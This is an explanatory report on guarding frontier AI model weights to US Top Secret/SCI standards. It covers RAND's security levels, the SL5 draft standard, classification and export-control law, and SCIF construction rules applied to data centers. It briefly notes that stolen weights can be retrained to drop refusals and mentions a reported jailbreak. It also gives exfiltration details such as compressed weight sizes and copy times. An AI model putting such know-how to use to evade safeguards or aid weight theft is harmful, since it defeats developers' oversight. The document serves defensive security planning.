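# Protecting AI Model Weights to US Top Secret and SCI Standards

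## What are Top Secret and SCI, and what would it mean to protect model weights the same way?

Top Secret is the US government's highest classification level. Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI) is intelligence kept in separate compartments, each with its own list of approved readers. The two are often written together as "TS/SCI", and many rules govern how to build rooms, wire networks, vet employees and track documents to protect them.

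In the past few years, several researchers and security specialists have proposed that the companies building the most capable AI systems guard their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, about as strictly as the government guards Top Secret and SCI information. The weights are unclassified private property, and most versions of the proposal would keep them that way and borrow only the safeguards. Borrowing them is difficult because the government wrote the rules for its own secrets, staff and contractors.

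### What a thief gets

A language model, the kind of AI behind a chatbot, turns the user's text into numbers, does arithmetic on them using billions of stored numbers called weights, and turns the result back into text. A training program sets the weights by adjusting them little by little while the model processes a very large amount of text. When training ends, the weights hold what the model has learned.

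Most later proposals start from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the nonprofit research organization RAND. The study focuses on the weights because training a model costs far more than running it. Training OpenAI's GPT-4 took an estimated several thousand processor-years and a reported $78 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra cost nearly $200 million to train. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words), on the estimate RAND used. A rival without the weights must therefore gather the chips, data and know-how and repeat the training. A rival who steals the weights can skip this and needs only some hardware and the model's architecture (the plan by which the numbers fit together), which a competent engineer might infer from the structure of the stolen file.

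The thief also escapes the developer's supervision. A company that offers its model over the internet can watch what customers ask, block dangerous requests and close accounts. It can't do any of this with a stolen copy running on someone else's machines, and whoever holds the copy can retrain it to comply with requests it was trained to refuse.

Stealing model weights means copying them, so the owner's file stays in place and the service keeps running. The company may learn of the theft late or never. RAND notes that most intrusions by advanced, persistent attackers last for years before anyone discovers them. Even if the company does find out, it has no remedy comparable to changing a stolen password, because it cannot change weights that are already on a foreign server. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, arguably two, and cites the spread of a Meta language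 model in 2023 and of a model from the French company Mistral in 2024.

Model weights are somewhat harder to steal because of their size. The weights of a frontier model (one at or beyond the state of the art) run to terabytes, too much to memorize and awkward to send out unnoticed, whereas an engineer can memorize the architecture. But they are less protected than their file size suggests. Models still perform decently when each weight is rounded to 4 bits, which shrinks a trillion-weight model from two terabytes at 16 bits per weight to half a terabyte, small enough for a pocket drive. RAND says that in models built from many specialized parts, even a quarter of the weights might give a thief dangerous capabilities. It advises defenders to assume that the effective size is at most a tenth of the actual size.

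Disclosing model weights, like disclosing a secret document, causes harm that nobody can undo. But a document can stay in a safe until somebody needs to read it, while a commercial model's weights have to be loaded on a great many chips, day and night, to earn money.

### Top Secret, SCI and need-to-know

Executive Order 13526, issued in December 2009, sets three levels of classification. *The Personnel Vetting Process*, a guide for security clearance applicants by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, gives the test for each. Information is Confidential if its unauthorized disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause damage to national security, Secret if it could cause "serious damage", and Top Secret if it could cause "exceptionally grave damage".

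The tests concern only harm to the nation. A file does not become Top Secret because it cost $200 million to make or because a competitor wants it. The argument for giving weights Top Secret treatment has to rest on what a hostile state or a terrorist group could do with the model, and it will be strong for some models and weak for others. RAND accordingly leaves out models whose weights are not critical to secure, and sees no point in guarding particular copies of a model that its developer has already published.

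Walsh and colleagues describe SCI as a designation that lets holders of a Top Secret clearance see specific information kept within control systems, compartments and subcompartments. It is not a fourth level above Top Secret, though it is often mistaken for one. One analyst may read intelligence from a source that another analyst with the same clearance does not know exists. If one of them is a spy, the loss is, in principle, limited to that person's compartments.

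A person can access classified information only if an adjudicator finds them eligible after a background investigation, the sponsoring agency grants the clearance, and they have a validated need to know the particular information. The last condition, usually called "need-to-know", means that cleared people see only what their work requires, whatever their rank.

The need-to-know principle applies fairly well to weights, because few people at an AI company need to read the weights themselves. Most only need to send the model a question and get an answer. Even at a security level well below its highest, RAND would let at most 100 people run their own code against the weights through a channel that restricts how much data comes out, at most 50 work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 make copies. The experts RAND consulted disagreed sharply about such limits. Some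 said weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others called a cut of that size unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

TS/SCI material is subject to rules on buildings, networks, people, records and inspection. Staff may store or discuss SCI only in a SCIF (Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility), a space the government has formally approved, or accredited, for that use. Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705) and its technical specifications cover a SCIF's walls, doors, alarms and soundproofing, along with TEMPEST measures, which stop equipment from leaking information through electrical, radio or similar emissions. The computers are on networks separated from the public internet. Employees undergo an investigation, then continuous automated checks of their criminal, credit, travel and other records. They must also report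 certain changes in their own lives and worrying behavior in other people. Custodians mark the material, log who handles it and account for it until it is destroyed. Inspectors examine the facility and its systems before approval and again afterwards.

### Classified weights and equivalent protection

Classification is a legal act in which an authorized official decides that information meets one of the damage tests. Federal rules then bind everyone who holds that information. If an official classified a set of weights as Top Secret, the developer could keep them only on approved systems in approved buildings, and only cleared staff could handle them. The order covers only information that the government owns, controls or has had produced for it, so the weights would first have to meet one of those conditions.

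Under equivalent protection, the weights stay unclassified and the company adopts safeguards as strong as those for Top Secret and SCI information, whether by choice, under a contract or because a regulator requires it. The company can still sell access to the model, and it can skip rules that make no sense for a data center. Walsh and colleagues explain that people cannot apply for a clearance on their own behalf; a government agency or a cleared contractor has to sponsor the applicant, whose official duties must require access to classified information. Looking after unclassified weights does not meet that requirement, however dangerous the weights may be, so the company must find its own substitute for the government's investigators. It also cannot rely on the criminal penalties specific to disclosing classified information.

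The US Department of War is planning a third arrangement, which is easy to confuse with these two. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review, the department wants to let companies such as OpenAI and xAI train copies of their models on secret material inside accredited data centers. Until now, models in classified settings have only read such material to answer questions. Training would put surveillance reports and battlefield assessments into the copy's weights. The government would own the data, and company staff would rarely get access, and only with a clearance. The copy would need protection because of the secret data the government put into it. The proposals for equivalent protection concern the company's original weights, which have all the model's general ability and would stay outside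 under whatever security the company has chosen.

### Where Top Secret appears on RAND's scale

RAND grades the security of AI systems from Security Level 1 (SL1) to Security Level 5 (SL5), according to the attacks a system should withstand.

| Level | Attacks the system should thwart | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyist hackers; better hackers attacking at random |
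| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals making a moderate effort | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority jobs |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Famous criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies |
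| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | The most capable states, in the handful of operations they care about most |

The assumed attacker becomes much stronger from SL1 to SL5. For SL1, it is one person with limited training, a few days and up to $1,000. For SL4, it is a hundred specialists with a year, $10 million and the resources of a state, and the SL5 attacker is much stronger still. Systems at the first four levels "can likely thwart" their attackers, but the definition of SL5 is weaker, saying only that a system "could plausibly" do so. RAND judged in 2024 that no one could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community.

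RAND gives each level a benchmark, a list of measures that it estimates to be the minimum for that level. Only the SL5 benchmark requires TS/SCI protection, as one of the 17 measures it adds to those of SL4. Under the three-sentence entry, headed "Standard Compliance", any system that contains the weights or has access to them should have protection equivalent to that required for TS/SCI. The entry refers companies to the manual for building SCIFs for some of the specifications and to the relevant government bodies for the rest. It does not require government accreditation.

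SL4 also mentions SCIFs but does not require one. The weights must be safe from eavesdropping and the simplest TEMPEST attacks, so the machines may not share a room with untrusted devices, stand in view of a window or back onto a thin wall with strangers behind it. Full protection of the kind a SCIF offers is required only at SL5. SL4 also calls for software that keeps trying to reach the internet from inside the network holding the weights, to test whether the isolation holds. RAND's catalog of attack methods cites Top Secret networks as a precedent, since many Secret and Top Secret networks run such software. One expert told RAND that unintended connections turned up on such networks about 300 times a year. The benchmarks for SL1, SL2 and SL3 do not mention Top Secret, SCI or SCIFs.

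RAND's security levels draw on government rules earlier than a search for those words alone would suggest, and a company at SL4 would already follow a good part of the government's regime. SL3 adopts the rules for contractors who hold Controlled Unclassified Information, which is government data that is sensitive but not secret. SL4 adopts the controls of FedRAMP High, the strictest tier of the federal program for approving cloud services. It also includes an insider-threat program that meets the government's standard for classified data, investor screening that draws on the rules about foreign influence over defense contractors, and, for anyone with direct access to the weights, a reliability program modeled on the one for people who handle nuclear weapons.

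RAND's three-sentence entry on TS/SCI is an informed judgment about what belongs on the SL5 list. RAND based its benchmarks on government guidance, published research and interviews with 32 experts, six of them information-security staff from national security agencies. It did not test whether TS/SCI protection keeps out the attackers that define SL5, and it says the benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but their views on SL4 and SL5 ranged widely. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The SL5 list also includes measures that go beyond an ordinary reading of the TS/SCI rules, such as eight independent layers of defense, so by RAND's own account a developer that met every TS/SCI requirement would not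 reach SL5 by that alone.

### Who has asked for it

The usual form of the idea comes from RAND's study, which followed an interim version in 2023. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, brought it to a much wider audience in the essay series *Situational Awareness*, which called for air-gapped data centers (with no connection to outside networks), SCIFs for research staff, and security clearances.

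The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold went further in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025), published in the magazine War on the Rocks that August. He proposed sorting models by risk. Low-risk models would stay unregulated. Intermediate-risk models would face safety evaluations and disclosure rules, with state-enforced secrecy for sensitive assets such as weights. For high-risk models, he wanted government-audited data centers, federal vetting and clearances for staff, and a new classification system that would make the models and the methods of building them state secrets. Arnold proposed formal classification even though he has written at length about the harm that excessive government secrecy does.

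Arnold was responding to people who believe AI companies already have enough reason to protect themselves, and to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who had proposed legally requiring developers to disclose their safety tests and plans. Arnold objected that disclosure does not stop spies and that a commercial firm cannot be expected to hold off a foreign intelligence service without help. Much of the evidence comes from an April 2025 report by the firm Gladstone AI, which described attacks costing under $20,000 that could paralyze a data center, Chinese components that might contain back doors, and a way to reconstruct a small model's architecture from its hardware's power use.

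This is a strong case for better security but a less direct one for classification. Shielding against leaky hardware and vetting parts suppliers work equally well whether or not the weights are classified. Classification would add federal clearances and criminal penalties, which are relevant mainly to another of Arnold's worries, that Chinese intelligence already has human sources with access to the laboratories. As a first step, Arnold endorsed a more modest bill, the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, which would have the National Security Agency's AI Security Center write a playbook on the vulnerabilities of advanced AI systems and how to protect them.

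Others have asked for the ability to reach this level of security, but not for companies to adopt it immediately. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Sella Nevo, the lead author of the RAND study, proposes a national program covering hardware, software, personnel and facilities. The program would give government and industry the option of SL5 should it become strategically important. The SL5 Task Force, a group of AI company staff, data center operators, chip suppliers and former officials, has a similar aim. It began work in March 2025 at the nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology. According to its paper *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, its mission is to make American developers able to switch on SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. The group thinks that, on the present course, AI will probably be automating AI research before anyone has reached SL5.

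In March 2026 the task force published *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed attempt so far to write the requirements down. It is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the National Institute of Standards and Technology's large catalog of security controls, so it contains mostly what SL5 adds or changes. Version 0.1 is a preliminary draft and concentrates on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips.

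The draft gives a concrete picture of equivalent protection because it adapts the government's rules in places by swapping the terms. Thiergart and colleagues replace classified information in ICD 705 with "SL5-protected information", meaning the designated models and associated secrets. The company's chief security officer or a site security manager replaces the accrediting official, and SenL-5, the top of a private five-step scale of Sensitivity Levels for staff, replaces a government clearance.

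The drafters follow TS/SCI most closely for buildings, but even there they apply only part of ICD 705. Which part depends on whether the company fears only theft of the weights and encryption keys, or also sabotage and the loss of its research ideas. For computer systems, they plan to work from the Defense Department's Impact Level 6, a baseline for cloud services that hold information up to Secret, one level below Top Secret. They are least confident in the Sensitivity Levels, their substitute for government clearances. They call these the strongest approximation a private company can feasibly manage, but leave open whether they are strong enough without the government's involvement.

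## Can the US government classify a company's model weights?

Under the rules in force in December 2026, the government cannot classify a model that a company built privately with its own money. It can classify weights that it owns, commissioned or controls, and it would almost certainly treat a model trained on secret data as secret. To classify other models, it would need a new law from Congress. Without one, it could use nuclear secrecy, patent secrecy or export controls, which cover fewer models or require less of the company.

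Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, sets the general rules and the three classification levels. Almost all classification rests on presidential orders like this one. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* identifies nuclear weapons information, which has its own statute, as the main exception. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises the system from the National Archives, was still applying the order in August 2026, according to its *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026). No replacement has appeared since.

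### The order's four conditions

An official can classify information for the first time only if it meets four conditions, which the White House's *21st Century Government* page gives in full:

1. The person deciding is an "original classification authority": the president, the vice president, an agency head or another official with written authority to classify.
2. The US government owns the information, produced it, had someone produce it, or controls it.
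3. The information falls into one of eight subject categories.
4. The official finds it reasonable to expect damage to national security from unauthorized disclosure, and can identify or describe that damage.

A frontier model could easily meet three of these conditions. Many agencies have officials with the authority, and one of the subject categories covers scientific and technological matters relating to national security. On damage, a US official said in June 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos model had found vulnerabilities in classified government systems, according to AP's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. Senator Mark Warner, citing the head of the National Security Agency, had said at a hearing that month that the tool broke into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. An official with those test results could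 easily describe the damage. A weaker model would be harder to classify, because the order forbids classification where there is significant doubt about the need for it. The order also forbids classifying anything to restrain competition.

Private weights fail the second condition. A company that trains a model with its investors' money owns the result and made it for itself, so the weights could meet the condition only if the government controlled them. The 2009 order does not define control. An earlier order, from 1995, defined it as the power of the agency that originated the information to regulate access to it, and no agency originates a private company's model. Although the 2009 order dropped that definition, this narrow reading is still more plausible than one that treats the power to block exports as control. Export rules cover so much that the broader reading would let the government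 classify a large part of the country's advanced technology.

A president could remove the ownership condition, since the order is the president's own, but an executive order cannot create mandatory rules or penalties unless a statute already supplies the power. De Mooy (2026) makes this point in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* about Executive Order 14409, which set up voluntary government testing of new models. A rewritten classification order could bind agencies, contractors and others who hold government licenses or grants, but the president would need a law to bind a company with no such ties. Most leading AI developers want government business, so contract terms may be a more practical way to bind them.

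### Models built for the government or trained on its secrets

If an agency pays a developer to build a model, the weights meet the ownership condition no matter who holds title to them, because the company produced them for the government. A contractor that thinks it has produced something that should be classified must immediately protect it as if it were classified and refer it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it.

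Mixed cases are harder. A commercial model is not produced for an agency that buys a subscription to it. If the agency pays for a special version, it can classify that version but not the underlying model. If the government supplied only part of the money or computing power for a general-purpose model, the contract's wording would probably matter more than the order's.

The Pentagon plans to train copies of commercial models, first on unclassified data such as commercial satellite imagery and then on secret material, The Decoder reports. Once a copy is trained on secret material, no official needs to make a new decision to classify it. Under the order's second procedure, derivative classification, anyone who restates classified information or generates it "in new form" must carry the original markings forward.

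Training on classified data may not count as generating the information in new form, since a model may retain very little of any one report. But nobody can show which of a trillion numbers hold which report, so the only safe course is to mark the whole file at the level of the most sensitive data that went into it. The order normally expects people to mark which portions of a document are classified, but they can't do this with weights. The company's original file would not need these markings because it was never trained on the classified data.

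### Restricted Data under the Atomic Energy Act

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 applies to information no matter who owns it. Its category of Restricted Data covers information about designing, making and using nuclear weapons and about producing nuclear material. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because it is secret from the moment anyone creates it, inside or outside government.

Zhang and Henderson, in *AI “Born Secret”?*, apply the doctrine to AI using a 1979 case. The magazine *The Progressive* was about to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which Howard Morland had pieced together from public material and interviews. The government argued that the danger lay in combining concepts that nobody had disclosed together before, and a court granted a preliminary injunction. A model that assembles a bomb design from public textbooks is in much the same position as Morland.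 Zhang and Henderson think a court would quite likely find such an output to be Restricted Data.

They are more tentative about the weights themselves. Published weights might be born secret if users can retrieve nuclear information from them, but if a model is behind a working filter, perhaps only its outputs would be. This distinction makes sense for judging what a developer communicates to its customers, but less so for theft, because a thief can run the weights without the filter.

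The attorney general can seek an injunction against anyone about to violate the Act. People who communicate Restricted Data intending to injure the United States, or with reason to believe that someone will use the data to do so, face fines and prison. Restricted Data also has its own handling regulations, which Executive Order 13526 leaves in place, so in principle the government could use the Act to require security measures for weights that a company made by itself. But the Act covers only nuclear information, which a model that can break into a bank or help design a pathogen may not contain. A developer could also try to remove nuclear information from the training text, though Zhang and Henderson note that a system capable of doing research might rediscover the secrets.

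### Secrecy orders on inventions

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 also applies to private work if the inventor has applied for a patent. The patent office shows sensitive applications to the defense agencies. If an agency concludes that publication would harm national security, the office withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. An order lasts up to a year, and the government can renew it repeatedly. Inventors who comply can claim compensation. Violating an order can lead to the loss of the right to the patent and up to two years in prison.

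A patent secrecy order could cover a new training method or chip design, but it is poorly suited to model weights. A patent application explains how an invention works, which doesn't require terabytes of numbers, and AI companies keep their weights as trade secrets to avoid disclosing them. If an order did apply, it would ordinarily forbid disclosure but would not require any particular building, network or staff vetting.

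### The export control on weights, 4E091

Export controls have come closest to regulating weights directly. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can require a license to send listed technology abroad or to release it to a foreign national inside the United States (a "deemed export").

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS added model weights to its list under the number 4E091. The entry covered what BIS described as certain advanced closed-weight models, meaning models with unpublished weights, if they were trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule*, which contained the entry, also covered some weights produced abroad, depending on the facility that produced them. A developer would have needed a license before covered weights crossed a border or reached a foreign national. The entry did not set a standard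 for securing weights within the United States.

No developer ever had to comply with the rule. On May 13, 2025, two days before the compliance date, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would rescind it. A year later, Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect, and that the decision not to enforce it was itself a rule that Commerce had to submit to Congress. Commerce issued the formal rescission only in November 2026, as part of new restrictions on the remote use of advanced chips. The rescission was to take effect on publication, scheduled for November 19, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

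### The directive of June 12, 2026

By then Commerce had used export controls to impose much broader restrictions. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a model for the general public, and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, for a limited group of customers. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, the company received a letter from Commerce requiring a license before it could export either model to any country or release it to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had less than ninety minutes to comply, according to Gizmodo's *Feds' legal basis for ban on Anthropic's most powerful models*. It could not sort its users by nationality, so it cut off everyone. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this the first known use of export controls against a particular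 frontier model.

The letter did not explain the security concern. Anthropic understood it to be a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. The company said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the demonstration it reviewed had revealed a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could also find.

The letter was an "is informed" notice, which BIS uses to tell a single company privately that it now needs a license. Lawfare explains that BIS can impose the requirement immediately, without the usual public comment. BIS has often sent such notices to chip exporters. This one relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence uses in a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but it applied to foreigners of every nationality. Four House members from both parties asked for the factual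 basis in a June 18 letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They also asked whether Commerce had followed the notice process that the statute requires for controls on emerging technology.

It is also unclear whether letting someone use a model counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it probably does not, because a deemed export requires the release of technology, and a customer who types a question and reads the answer never sees the weights, architecture or source code. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. Commerce could reply that customers can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. The essay counters that export law does not treat sharing a program's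 machine-readable code as a deemed export, even though engineers can, with great effort, reconstruct the source code from it.

The same essay concludes, however, that giving someone access to the weights themselves probably is a release of technology. The directive's legal basis was therefore strongest for a small number of Anthropic's staff and weakest for the hundreds of millions of customers who lost the service. That legal basis may be changing. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS used to advise that renting out computing power fell outside the export rules, but the November 2026 rule now restricts it for some customers.

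On June 26, Commerce exempted a list of approved organizations and Anthropic's foreign employees. It withdrew the controls altogether on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively, according to DW. Mondaq's *Choosing Between U.S. And Chinese AI Models* notes that nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Companies therefore have no published standard for predicting the next such letter.

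For nearly three weeks the government had kept the public from using two models, while the weights stayed on the same servers. This kind of license requirement restricts who may receive a model but does little to prevent theft. Export law can lead to security measures indirectly, because BIS can make a license conditional on a technology control plan. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) lists what these plans usually include, such as physical security, information security, staff screening and training. This is probably the closest existing law comes to requiring protection for private weights with no nuclear content. But its purpose is to keep technology from foreigners, so an American employee who gives the weights to another American in California has not exported them.

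### The case for classifying weights

Congress could remove the ownership obstacle, as it did for nuclear information. Lawmakers would then have to decide whether classification is worth having.

The best argument for classification is that any weaker measure depends on the company's own choices. A developer that guards its weights as tightly as Top Secret information pays for the buildings, does research more slowly and loses staff, while a careless rival avoids all of this and gets to market sooner. Classification would put all developers under the same rules and add the federal clearances and criminal penalties that equivalent protection lacks. And if Mythos did what Warner described, a copy of its weights is a way into the government's own secret systems. The law strictly protects those systems but lets the company decide how well to guard the weights, which is hard to defend.

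The First Amendment is probably not a major obstacle to classifying model weights. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) compares weights with the code in *Bernstein*, a 1990s case about an encryption program that an academic wanted to publish. A federal appeals court distinguished between source code, which people read and discuss, and object code, which only instructs a machine. Weights look more like object code, so Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably does not protect them. This argument may be too quick, since some researchers publish weights so that others can study them, and *Bernstein* does not bind other courts. But the conclusion seems more likely right than wrong.

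### The case against

The free-speech problem becomes serious once secrecy extends from the weights to the ideas behind them, as it would under Arnold's proposal to make the methods of building high-risk models state secrets. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which researchers write in readable code and discuss in papers. A ban on publishing such research would be a classic prior restraint, which courts presume unconstitutional unless the government can show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. A law confined to weights would be more likely to survive a court challenge, but it would leave a rival free to learn the methods and train its own model.

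A more basic objection is that classification would conflict with commercial use. Under Executive Order 13526, a person has a need to know only if they require the information to perform or assist "a lawful and authorized governmental function". An engineer who keeps a bank's chatbot running does not meet that test. Someone would also have to decide whether each answer from a classified model is itself classified, as information generated in new form from a classified source. An agency could issue a guide declaring the answers unclassified, but accommodating the engineers would be harder. Unless Congress wrote a different rule for them, classification would turn a commercial product into a government program.

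A company whose model weights were classified would want compensation. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use, and the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can count as property. The government would argue that it was regulating something dangerous and hadn't taken any property. It is uncertain how a court would rule, but compensation for a model with hundreds of millions of users could be enormous.

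The government's record on classification is also discouraging. In 2017, the last year with government-wide figures, agencies reported 58,501 original classification decisions and 49 million derivative ones, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute. A company that believed an agency had classified its model wrongly could challenge the decision and eventually appeal to an interagency panel. Many models would be obsolete before the panel reached them, because it has more than 1,200 cases waiting. ISOO attributes over half of those cases to agencies that missed their deadlines.

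Finally, classification cannot protect weights that are already public. The order lets an agency reclassify information it has released only if the information can reasonably be recovered, and nobody can recover a file from thousands of private computers. The government dropped its case against *The Progressive* within months, after a newspaper printed similar material. Entry 4E091 excluded published weights, and the export rules generally exempt software that is widely available.

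The value of secrecy therefore depends on how far the secret model is ahead of the best one anyone can download. In May 2026, the US government's own evaluators estimated that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. In July, Mondaq reports, they judged another open Chinese model, GLM-5.2, comparable overall to an American model released about six months earlier. The order's default is to keep information classified for ten years if an official cannot name an earlier date for declassification. By these estimates, classifying a model would keep its abilities from becoming widely available for well under a year. Supporters can fairly reply that if the model finds vulnerabilities in classified systems, six months is enough time to patch many of them.

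## Can an AI data center meet the building rules for secret intelligence?

An AI data center can mostly meet these rules. The government's requirements for walls, doors, locks and alarms are less strict than their reputation suggests, and a concrete data center on a fenced campus already meets many of them. The harder parts are the radio shielding that the SL5 Standard adds, the steady flow of repair workers, how fast AI companies build, and equipment made abroad.

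Secure data centers already exist. Amazon opened a cloud region for Top Secret data in 2014, and the Pentagon's planned training on secret data depends on accredited data centers. A frontier developer would have to secure a data center with thousands of racks while meeting a commercial deadline.

### Storing Top Secret material

eCFR's *§ 2001.43 Storage*, part of the online edition of the federal regulations, permits three places for Top Secret information. It can go in a security container that the General Services Administration (GSA) has approved, in a vault, or in an "open storage area", a specially built room where material may lie outside a safe. With a container, the holder must add one of three safeguards: a cleared employee who checks it every two hours, an alarm that brings someone within 15 minutes, or "security in depth" (layers of protection around the place) combined with a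 high-grade lock. An open storage area always needs an alarm. Someone must respond within 15 minutes if the area has security in depth, and within five if it does not.

A spare copy of the weights on a drive is probably best kept in a safe. Weights in use are spread across the memory of running chips, so the hall that holds them has to count as open storage. eCFR's *§ 2001.53 Open storage areas* sets minimum construction standards for such a room. The walls, floor and ceiling must be permanent and joined to one another, and a break-in must leave visible marks. The entrance needs a built-in combination lock, and any window with a view of classified work needs a covering. Most data halls have solid walls and no windows, so the owner would mainly need to change the locks and put steel across the ducts.

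The response times are less suited to protecting weights. A drive that writes one gigabyte a second can copy half a terabyte, the size of a compressed trillion-weight model, in a little over eight minutes. An intruder would first have to get the weights unencrypted from a machine, which is for computer security rather than guards to prevent. But if the encryption has failed, a guard who arrives after 15 minutes is too late, while one who arrives after five may still interrupt the copying. A developer copying this rule would be safer choosing the shorter time, even where the regulations allow the longer one.

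### What a SCIF adds

ICD 705 applies the same alarm times to SCIFs and adds detailed requirements for the room. These are set out in the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021), a manual of more than a hundred pages that still leaves room for judgment. The accrediting official and the site's security manager assess the threats to each proposed SCIF, and the official may accept a non-standard solution that protects at least as well as the standard one. Some items, such as the combination lock, allow no substitute. A builder needs a waiver to exceed the standard as well as to fall short of it.

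The perimeter must be continuous from the true floor to the true ceiling, so a data hall's walls must extend below any raised floor and above any hanging ceiling. The standard wall is three layers of gypsum board on metal or wooden studs, with sound-deadening fill between them. Open storage without security in depth also requires steel mesh or plywood inside the wall. Only a vault needs eight inches of reinforced concrete. An existing brick or concrete wall is acceptable if it is as strong as the wall in the manual, and a fence with a controlled gate can count as security in depth. An AI campus with a fence and concrete halls would therefore meet or exceed the wall standard and, with the official's agreement, qualify for the 15-minute response.

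These walls are meant to slow an intruder, show signs of entry and keep the alarm useful, but they would not stop a raid. When the alarm goes off, the response force secures the outside and waits for someone with SCI access, who normally has up to 60 minutes to arrive and inspect the interior. The alarm needs 24 hours of backup power, and only US companies using US citizens may install it at a domestic site.

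A SCIF has one main door, with an approved deadbolt, a combination lock and an access control device. It can have other doors where building codes require them and the official agrees, and emergency exits need alarms that are always on. The manual provides for steel roll-up doors that bolt from the inside, so the rules don't rule out a loading dock. Where no guard recognizes people by sight, an automatic system must check two of three things: a badge, a PIN, and a fingerprint or similar trait. The system may admit no more than one unauthorized person in 10,000 attempts. These rules don't limit the size of the room, and the manual covers SCIFs that occupy a whole building, where the checks apply at the building's outer wall.

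Thiergart and colleagues adapt the SCIF into a Red Zone, which must contain every system with a network path to protected information. Areas with no such path are Black Zones and may share the building. The Red Zone keeps the SCIF's unbroken enclosure, alarms and response times, but is stricter in several ways. It has no windows unless a safety code requires them. Every entrance needs a vestibule with two interlocking doors and sensors that detect a second person slipping through, whereas ICD 705 only recommends a vestibule where practical. A loaded server rack won't fit in a vestibule meant for one person, so an operator would also need an interlocked loading bay and a way to check that nobody is hiding behind the delivery.

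The Weight Enclave sits inside the Red Zone as a "compartmented area" sits inside a SCIF. If the SCIF is approved for open storage, a private office with access control on its door is enough physical protection for a compartment. Thiergart and colleagues have not decided whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building, and that choice would greatly affect the cost of nearly everything below.

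### Openings for power and cooling

A data center needs openings in its walls to bring in electricity and let out heat. Under ICD 705, builders should keep such openings to a minimum. Any vent or duct larger than 96 square inches, slightly more than a sheet of letter paper, needs bars or a grille unless it is less than six inches across in one direction or has closely spaced metal baffles. The bars are half-inch steel, six inches apart, and the builder must leave a hatch so an inspector can see them.

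An air-cooled hall has duct openings many times that size. It can still comply, because the rule sets no maximum and bars spaced six inches apart block little of the air, but the work requires a lot of welding and many hatches. Liquid cooling replaces some of the ducts with pipes too narrow for a person to fit through. Metal pipes can carry electrical signals out of the room, so the government's emissions specialist may ask for grounding or a non-conducting section in each pipe.

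The rule on power lines is harder to meet. Electrical lines should enter a SCIF at a single point, which is easier to watch and filter. Data center operators prefer two separate feeds, so that digging in one place can't cut both. The manual uses "should" for this rule and "shall" elsewhere, so an official could presumably approve two entry points with filters on each.

Utilities that serve other areas need special approval to pass through a SCIF. This rule is easy to meet in a building with one occupant but hard where several tenants share a cooling loop. The operator must also list every outside connection to the systems that control power, lighting and temperature, including any that allow remote monitoring. Thiergart and colleagues also require dedicated power conditioning to stop an eavesdropper from learning what the machines are doing by measuring the current they draw. They do not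 specify how far Red Zones need separate power, cooling and fire suppression.

### Soundproofing a room where nobody talks

An ordinary SCIF wall must meet Sound Group 3, so people outside may faintly hear loud speech but cannot understand it. Rooms with loudspeakers or video conferencing must meet Sound Group 4, so even loud singing or a radio at full volume is faint or inaudible outside. These guidelines are meant to keep passers-by from overhearing classified conversations. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center states that they are not meant to defeat deliberate technical interception of sound.

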